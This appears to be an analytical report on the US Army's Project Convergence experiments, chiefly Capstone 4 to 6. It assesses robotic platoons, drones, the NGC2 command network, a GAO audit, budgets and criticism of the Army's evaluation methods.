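The ground robots' reported success was drawing fire. Young and Winstead say the robots posed "a significant dilemma for the enemy" and attracted direct fire and artillery or mortar fire that might otherwise have hit soldiers. This supports Coffman's argument for sending machines first, but their account would be much more informative if it included the number of robots lost. The platoon had only three Origins, and if the enemy destroyed all of them in the first few minutes, the infantry would have to continue without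 them.

The trials apparently had no comparison unit, so nobody can say how much of the success came from the robots. A fair comparison would have the same paratroopers fight with and without the robotic platoon. When fighting without it, they would ideally get 18 extra soldiers and some extra firepower, because a battalion that receives more people and weapons should do better even if none of the weapons is robotic.

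*Table of Knowledge acts as think tank for Project Convergence* (Patterson, 2024) describes a team of analysts who turned questions, such as how robots help units maneuver, into hypotheses. Observers collected data for the Army, and the analysts called an observation an "insight" only after seeing it several times. At Fort Irwin, some of the training center's own coaches worked with the robotic platoon and the paratroopers, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *U.S. Soldiers bring HMI into the fight during Project Convergence* (2024).

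Requiring repeated observations helps analysts avoid being misled by one lucky attack, but it does not replace a comparison. Analysts could watch drones find enemy forces first in ten battles without learning whether the unit's ordinary scouts would have found them too. The missing comparison matters because the team planned to send its findings to Pentagon leaders and Congress to help with budget decisions.

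Even less is known about robots with armored units. Before Capstone 4, Rainey had outlined a company of 14 tanks with four robots, ten more soldiers and a couple more armored vehicles. He said the robots could not keep up with fast-moving tanks, so early work would concentrate on defense. Young and Winstead write that their platoon fought under the cavalry squadron, but they do not separate those results from the platoon's results with the paratroopers.

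### What went wrong

The infantry often fired too early. Young and Winstead write that soldiers in the leading rifle platoon engaged the enemy before the ground robots could make first contact, which was the robots' purpose.

The article does not explain why this happened. The robots may have been too close to the infantry, so that soldiers could already see the enemy when the robots reached him. A soldier who sees an enemy within range has a good reason to fire, regardless of the plan. More training might help, but the robots may also need to be faster or able to work farther ahead.

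Young and Winstead report that the ground robots could not operate far from their controllers unless a drone overhead relayed the signal. Their article does not give the range with or without a relay. They want a drone dedicated to this job, which would probably help, but soldiers would have one more aircraft to power and protect, and the ground robots would depend on it. L3Harris reported a long control range for its combat vehicle, so distance was not a problem for every robot at the event.

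Power was another constraint, although Young and Winstead give no battery times. Ghost Robotics, which makes the robot dog, says the dog can run for about three hours. A unit that sets out before dawn and attacks several hours later would need to carry the dog, switch it off for part of the journey or bring spare batteries.

According to Defense News, the Army "jammed itself" with radio interference, and a friendly drone swarm fell out of the sky. Miller said the Army solved the problem by turning on a feature that managed how its Wi-Fi routed traffic. The equipment already had the feature, so the repair was easy once someone had found the cause.

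The repair also suggests that the trouble was crowded airwaves rather than a powerful jammer, since better routing can keep friendly devices from interfering with each other but might do little against an enemy who deliberately floods the same frequencies. Young and Winstead do not describe the swarm's crash, but they warn that radios, drones and robots can jam one another and that units must plan their frequency use in advance. Miller expected the problem to grow as the Army fielded more cheap machines.

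At Fort Irwin, a ground robot fired a mine-clearing line charge from a small launcher, but the explosives did not go off. A line charge is a rope of explosives launched across a minefield to set off or destroy the mines in its path. Army leaders told Defense News that glitches were common and that a working version would be much safer for soldiers.

The robot carried the charge forward and launched it, so the failure is better evidence about the explosive system than about robotics. In battle, the path would still be full of mines, with an unexploded charge lying across it. Unless the unit had another robot and charge ready, it would have to wait, go around or send people to clear the mines. One failure does not establish a failure rate, and the Army did not say how often the system had worked.

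Most of these difficulties affected the ground robots more than the drones, and Miller likewise considers ground robotics the harder problem. A drone can fly over a ditch that would stop a small vehicle, and it usually has a clearer radio path to its operator. The American Legion reports that soldiers had used small drones at Fort Irwin for years, while Capstone 4 was the first major combat training operation in which the Army used its robot dogs. Young and Winstead conclude that the ground robots need much more work on durability, power and control.

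Successful air operations create more work for commanders, who have to keep drones, loitering munitions and crewed aircraft apart by assigning them different altitudes and times. The Army was also still writing its rules for armed drones in small units, because these weapons are partly aircraft and partly artillery. A platoon may learn the controls in two weeks, but its battalion also has to learn how to coordinate everything the platoon launches.

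### The British battlegroup

Forces News reported a British contingent of 600, but the UK government later put the number of British Army personnel at about 500. Neither explains the difference. Army Recognition's *British Army soldiers engage in pioneering PC-C4 war experiment in California* (2024) says that a reconnaissance and strike brigade led the contingent, which included the 2nd Battalion of the Royal Yorkshire Regiment and members of the Ranger Regiment, a special operations unit.

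The British tested robots in a battlegroup, a force built around a battalion, with supporting troops that included engineers, artillery, electronic warfare equipment and drones. This force was larger and more varied than the American 18-soldier platoon. At Fort Irwin, a Robotic Platoon Vehicle with a machine gun covered Yorkshire soldiers as they moved between buildings. Hernandez photographed two armed, eight-wheeled electric vehicles supporting British infantry in a similar setting. The contingent also tried a device intended to make mortar fire more accurate and a powered trailer that could push a squad's vehicle.

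British officials said much more about what they hoped to learn than what they found. Brig. Neil Budd, the contingent's commander, told Forces News that the event was helping the army develop new capabilities and become more lethal. He did not say how often the robots broke down, how many soldiers it took to run them or whether the battlegroup fought better with them.

Brig. Mike Cornwell, who heads the British Army's development of future forces, expects robots and drones to increase the distance at which a battlegroup can find and strike an enemy from 3–5 kilometers to 10–15. His forecast, in British Army Review's *Accelerating Modernisation* (2024), is for a program that includes explosive first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Cornwell says the army had experimented extensively with the technology, but he does not attribute the threefold increase to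 Capstone 4.

The British Army continued with the idea. At the next capstone in 2025, Col. Toby Till, whose trials group oversees the robotic battlegroup, said the event was a chance to show allies what equipment the British were using and how they would use it (Australian Department of Defence, 2025). When a member of Parliament asked about the scope of British participation, defense minister Luke Pollard replied that it kept the army "interoperable, digitally connected and prepared". His answer (Pollard, 2026, *USA*) doesn't include results from the robot trials.

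## What later tests, audits and purchases show

The Army took two ideas from Capstone 4 into its later budgets. These were Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a program to replace its many separate command systems with shared data and applications, and units that mix soldiers and robots. How the Army handled these ideas is indirect evidence about the 2024 experiment, because the officials who decided could see measurements that the public could not. The evidence is imperfect, since budgets and the war in Ukraine also influenced what the Army bought.

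### NGC2 from pretend nodes to a division

At Capstone 4, NGC2 was a rudimentary demonstration of passing data. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, who led the Army's command-and-control modernization team a year later, said it was mostly pretend, according to DefenseScoop's *How the Army built Next-Gen Command and Control*. Notional nodes stood in for the vehicles and headquarters that a real network would connect, so Capstone 4 could not show whether a unit could fight with the system.

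The demonstration helped persuade the Army to build Next Gen C2. Col. Michael Kaloostian, one of two officers whom Rainey had told to "fix the network", said that without the demonstration "Next Gen C2 never happens". In September 2024 the Army tried the system on a deliberately strained network. Before Capstone 5, engineers spent about a month fixing faults at a laboratory that reproduces the Army's field network.

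At Capstone 5, in March 2025, a real armored battalion took NGC2 to Fort Irwin in its tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, with a brigade command post and a corps headquarters above it. The Army usually gives new network equipment to light infantry first, because they have fewer vehicles to fit it into, but this time it started with the hardest case, an armored unit. The battalion's commander, Lt. Col. Tad Coleman, was impressed by how light the equipment was, but he and his soldiers spoke to DefenseScoop before they had used it in the mock battle.

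GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit of the Army's network programs, describes the system's four layers and totals what the Army requested for each in fiscal 2026.

| Layer | What it provides | Fiscal 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The maps and tools that soldiers use | $215 million |
| Data | A common source of information for all the applications | $140 million |
| Infrastructure | Computers and cloud storage | $1,211 million |
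| Transport | Radios and satellite links that carry the data | $1,742 million |

The main change is the shared data layer, which lets officers directing troops or artillery open the same drone video as intelligence staff. Previously, the video might go only to intelligence staff, who then had to pass on what they saw by radio or message.

From August 2025, the 4th Infantry Division tested a version with Anduril software almost every month, while the 25th Infantry Division received a rival version from Lockheed Martin. GAO cites an Army Test and Evaluation Command report on a 4th Division trial in early 2026. The evaluators found the transport layer resilient but added that the trial had not stressed it "to the fullest capacity".

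Capstone 6 was a much harder test. From 20 to 29 July 2026, nearly 10,000 people from the 4th Infantry Division and four allied countries fought the resident opposing force at Fort Irwin. The temperature reached 50.5 degrees Celsius, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*. Ellis, by then the division's commander, said that "what really worked" was the common picture of where his soldiers were and where the enemy seemed to be (Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026)).

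Soldiers agreed that the live location tracking was useful, and they liked some of the AI applications. But they told reporters that hardware overheated, some applications lacked data they needed, and equipment lost its connection fairly often, as DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* recounts. Some cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water.

The network went from notional nodes to a division in the field in 28 months, which is fast for a military network. The last step is the most convincing because the division kept manufacturers' staff out of the training area, whereas in 2024 programmers were on hand to rewrite software during the event.

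### The Army's decision to scale and the GAO audit

On the last day of Capstone 6, the Army announced that NGC2 was ready to scale across the force, starting with I Corps headquarters in Washington State later in 2026. The statement, *Army leaders* (U.S. Army, 2026), also quotes Ellis calling the system "functional but not optimized".

Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying command systems, told DefenseScoop that providing the data and application layers to higher headquarters was more straightforward than getting the right radios and small computers to units at the front. Those two layers made up about 11 percent of the fiscal 2026 request. The rest was for infrastructure and transport, which include the kinds of equipment that had trouble in the heat. The claim of readiness is therefore stronger for headquarters software than for the part of the system that costs the most.

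The announcement also came before the evaluation was finished. In August the Army Test and Evaluation Command told a reporter that the Army was still working on the results and had nothing to share. By then the Army had chosen Anduril to lead the common data layer, under a 10-year contract worth up to $20 billion. The Army may have based that choice on a year of smaller tests, but it could not have used finished results from Capstone 6.

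Three weeks after the announcement, GAO published its audit. Auditors approved of the way the Army collected feedback from soldiers and adjusted its requirements. Their criticism concerned planning:

- The Army had a tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but no detailed schedule of which units would receive the system in which year.
- It had identified costs of about $3.3 billion through fiscal 2026, but had no estimate for the system's whole life.

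Based on some of GAO's figures, the Army could miss its goal by one unit even if nothing goes wrong. When Army officials described annual costs, they assumed that two units would receive the system each year. If the Army finishes three divisions and I Corps by the end of fiscal 2027, as its short-term plans suggest, 11 of the 15 units would remain. At two a year, the Army would equip 10 of them by the end of 2032.

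The 4th Infantry Division's equipment, software and licenses cost more than $1 billion. At that price, eleven divisions would cost more than $11 billion, excluding the corps and upkeep, although lighter divisions should cost less. Defense Daily's *Army Details Request For Budget Line Consolidation In FY ‘27* reports that the fiscal 2027 request is meant to pay for the full system in two divisions.

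Army officials told GAO that they wanted to finish the prototype tests before estimating long-term costs, so that the estimate would reflect what they had learned. GAO answered that the Army can start with a rough estimate and update it. GAO recommended a unit-by-unit schedule and a preliminary cost estimate for the whole program, in time for the fiscal 2028 budget request. The Defense Department agreed with both recommendations.

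The Army's statement and the audit are compatible, because a network can work well enough to issue to more units even if nobody knows what it will cost to issue it to all of them. GAO examined NGC2 and a stopgap network program that preceded it but did not evaluate Capstone 4, so its findings don't resolve any questions about that experiment.

### Money and plans for robotic units

The Army first requested money for human-machine integrated formations in its fiscal 2025 budget. It asked for $33 million to give infantry and armored units an initial capability, according to Defense News. The White House published that budget on 11 March 2024, nine days before Capstone 4 ended, so the request reflects the Army's existing plans, not the results of the Fort Irwin trials.

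Officials then planned to field the first human-machine platoon in fiscal 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. Defense Daily reported the target as "around" that year.

Soon after the plan, in May 2025, Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll and Gen. George announced a reorganization called the Army Transformation Initiative in *Letter to the Force* (Driscoll and George, 2025). They promised to re-examine every requirement and eliminate the unnecessary ones. *2025 Army Transformation Initiative (ATI) Force Structure and Organization* (Feickert and M'Bai, 2026) lists how to measure the initiative's effectiveness among the open issues for Congress.

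Around the same time, the Army cancelled the competition for its Robotic Combat Vehicle. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* says the Army had wanted these vehicles as scouts and escorts for crewed ones, partly to deter ambushes. Rainey had a similar job in mind for robots at first contact. Minadeo (2025) reported in *Senate authorizers still want the Army to buy six RCVs next year* that senators tried to save some of the work by adding $19 million for six more vehicles to their version of the defense bill.

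Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs, who now runs the Army's office for buying autonomous systems, attributed the cancellation to cost and survivability in Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*. He said cheap drones with explosives had made an expensive ground robot too easy to destroy. Rasch had worried in 2023 about robots too costly to risk, and the Army now wanted machines it could afford to lose in large numbers.

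In the fall of 2025 the Army chose the drone maker AeroVironment to supply the formation program's software for planning missions and controlling the robots, according to Defense Daily's *AV Tapped As Lead Software Integrator For Army's Human-Machine Integrated Formation Effort*. By December the future of that award and others in the program was uncertain, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The Army's chief buyer, Brent Ingraham, was to decide in 2026 which parts of the program to keep. The Army does not appear to have announced a decision.

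A different office has since taken up the idea. *CPE Mission Autonomy Overview* (Gibbs and Keller, 2026), a set of briefing slides, lists robotic capability for whole formations as the top priority. The slides list Lt. Col. Jonathan Judy, who had spoken for the earlier program, as head of a team for supply and protection robots. They also identify power and crowded radio frequencies as problems to solve, both of which had affected the robotic platoon in 2024. The planned capabilities include remotely delivered mine-clearing charges, so the Army is still interested in them even though one failed to explode at Capstone 4.

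Funding has grown, though the figures are hard to compare. *Ground Robotics*, a page in HigherGov's commercial budget database, lists a request of $227.0 million for fiscal 2026. This is almost seven times the original $33 million, but it covers robots for engineer and supply units as well as infantry and armor. In another summary, HigherGov describes an "Autonomy Formation" effort for armored and infantry units that closely matches the original program's purpose.

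The Army reorganized further in October 2026, when a memo ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and a single office with authority over the purchase of priority autonomous systems. The memo did not specify the command's leader, location or start date, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The same month, Federal News Network's *Army creates new formations to test autonomous warfare* (2026) quoted Miller, who pointed to commercial delivery robots and said "surely your Army can figure this out". He sounded more confident than he had about ground robotics in 2024, but delivery robots do not have to cross mined desert or operate under enemy fire.

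In November the Army held a live-fire test in Germany with drones, ground robots and existing missiles while it weighed options for future formations (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). So in late 2026 the Army has money, offices and new trials for robotic units, but it does not appear to have fielded the first platoon or decided what such a unit should look like.

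### Robots and drones at Capstones 5 and 6

In the Capstone 5 scenario, robotic ground vehicles led the attack to retake Fort Irwin from an imaginary occupier. Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* notes that the Army did not yet have such vehicles. *Project Convergence Capstone 5 experiments at NTC* (Enoch and Miller, 2025), written for the event's own press office, calls human-machine formations "crucial to survivability and lethality" during an attack through obstacles, but gives no losses or comparison to support this. Neither article quotes a soldier on how the robots performed.

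Soldiers spoke much more freely about drones at Capstone 6. The fullest account is DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), which draws on interviews with cavalry scouts and other troops. 1st Lt. Nicholas LeClair's platoon lost two armored vehicles in simulated combat on the first day. He said the survivors set up a drone in a corner of the valley and destroyed passing enemy vehicles without exposing themselves. Cpl. Emiliano Lopez said scouts had to leave their vehicles less often because a drone could check the ground ahead.

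This is Rainey's idea working on a small scale, with a drone making first contact instead of a soldier on foot. One unit also had software that let a single operator fly three drones, whereas in 2024 each of the platoon's armed ground robots needed two soldiers.

The drones had drawbacks that a short demonstration would not reveal. On their first day, one team of scouts tried to carry a drone in its case and 11 batteries up to an observation post. "Everyone was drained," said Spc. Christopher Frank, and the team settled on two batteries. With the lighter load they could make the climb, but they had far less flying time.

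Anduril advertises a range of more than 12 miles for its Bolt-M attack drone, but Sgt. Ramontez Bennett had flown it less than half that far. This was partly because the drones shared the sky with the division's other aircraft and had only short windows to fly. The Bolt-M could also overheat if it hovered while looking for a target, and ridges blocked radio signals. Frank said his team sometimes moved an antenna uphill to restore the connection, even though this might give away its position.

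Manufacturers disputed some of the complaints. A spokesperson for Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, said the company had "very little time" to train the operators. If so, inexperience caused some of the trouble, and a trained unit might do better. But an army at war also has to give new equipment to soldiers who have had little time to train, so the operators' difficulties are relevant to whether the drones are ready.

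None of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were connected to NGC2, although Anduril said the Bolt-M was. These scouts were evidently not using the Army's two main efforts since Capstone 4 together, either because they had no connection or because they did not know about it.

### Jensen's forecast

Jensen, the wargaming specialist who doubted the Army's schedule in 2024, told Defense News that "most people overestimate the speed" of developing new ways to use even proven technology. The Army has not yet missed its target, because fiscal 2027 ends in September 2027. But it put the contracts behind that target under review in 2025, and some of the groundwork for robotic units is recent. Fort Benning ran its first pilot course for leaders of robot-equipped units in February 2026 (Murnin, 2026, *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*).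 That October, the Army created the job of robotics technician to advise commanders on using autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*).

His forecast looks right so far, though for more reasons than he gave. He assumed that the engineering was sound and that tactics and organization would cause the delay. But the ground robots also had trouble with range and durability, the war in Ukraine changed what kind of robot was worth buying, and the Army reorganized the offices in charge. The forecast fits drones less well, because the Army could give them to existing scout platoons without creating a new kind of unit.

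At a conference in 2026, a man who had worked on Army robotics for several years asked Gibbs whether the new office was "just another reset". Gibbs replied that the technology was much more mature and that private investment in defense had grown enormously. Both points are reasons to expect better machines, but they are weaker evidence that the Army will keep one plan long enough to build units around them.

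### Criticism of the method

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had warned earlier that oversized experiments yield unclear results. If a division tries 90 new things in ten days and wins, it is hard to know which of them helped. In 2022, the Congressional Research Service asked how the Army would use Project Convergence's findings in decisions about its units and equipment.

One reply to Heritage is that the Army assigns people to collect data. Borgeson (2026) reports in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* that more than 100 assessors collected data at Capstone 6 and passed their observations to the Army's analysts. The Army Test and Evaluation Command also matched soldiers' complaints with records from the equipment. If a soldier said an application had frozen, evaluators could check whether the software, the computer or the radio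 was at fault.

This method is good for finding faults, but it cannot establish whether the division fought better than it would have with its old systems, and the Army has not published a comparison. The command focused its evaluation on NGC2, so it examined the drones less closely, although observers recorded what soldiers said about them.

The Army also changed the event's design. Lt. Gen. David Hodne, then deputy head of Army Futures Command, told reporters that the Army had divided capabilities among separate events in 2024 but put them into "one coherent warfighting framework" for Capstone 5. Capstone 5 still had a second scenario in the Pacific, so the change applied mainly to the California part. A single scenario is more realistic, because an attack by robots may depend on artillery, jamming and supplies arriving on time. But it makes Heritage's problem worse, because a failure in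 any of these can spoil the attack and hide how well the robots worked.

The better answer to Heritage is the series of smaller trials that the 4th Infantry Division held before Capstone 6. Each trial had its own goals, and the Army's evaluators wrote detailed reports after several of them. Engineers could fix a fault and try again the next month. A large event is more useful after such a series, when its purpose is to test whether parts that already work separately also work together under pressure.

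Army leaders also argue that failure is useful. Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, said during Capstone 6 that the Army would "walk away" from equipment that did not live up to its advertising. Officials did not name any system they would drop, which weakens the argument because outsiders cannot see whether the Army follows through. The Army did cancel the Robotic Combat Vehicle, but Gibbs attributed that decision to cost and the threat from drones, not to a failure at Project Convergence.

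NGC2 is the Army's best evidence on the Congressional Research Service's question. A demonstration in 2024 led to a battalion trial, then to a division and to purchases, and GAO confirms that the Army rewrote its requirements in response to tests. The link between the robotic platoon's trials and a decision about units is much harder to trace. The cavalry squadron that had learned at Capstone 6 how many batteries to leave behind held its final formation about a week later, before the Army disbanded it. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that observers had recorded the squadron's lessons for official reports. At a Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) hearing in June 2026, a senator was still asking how lessons from the Army's experiments were shaping what it buys.
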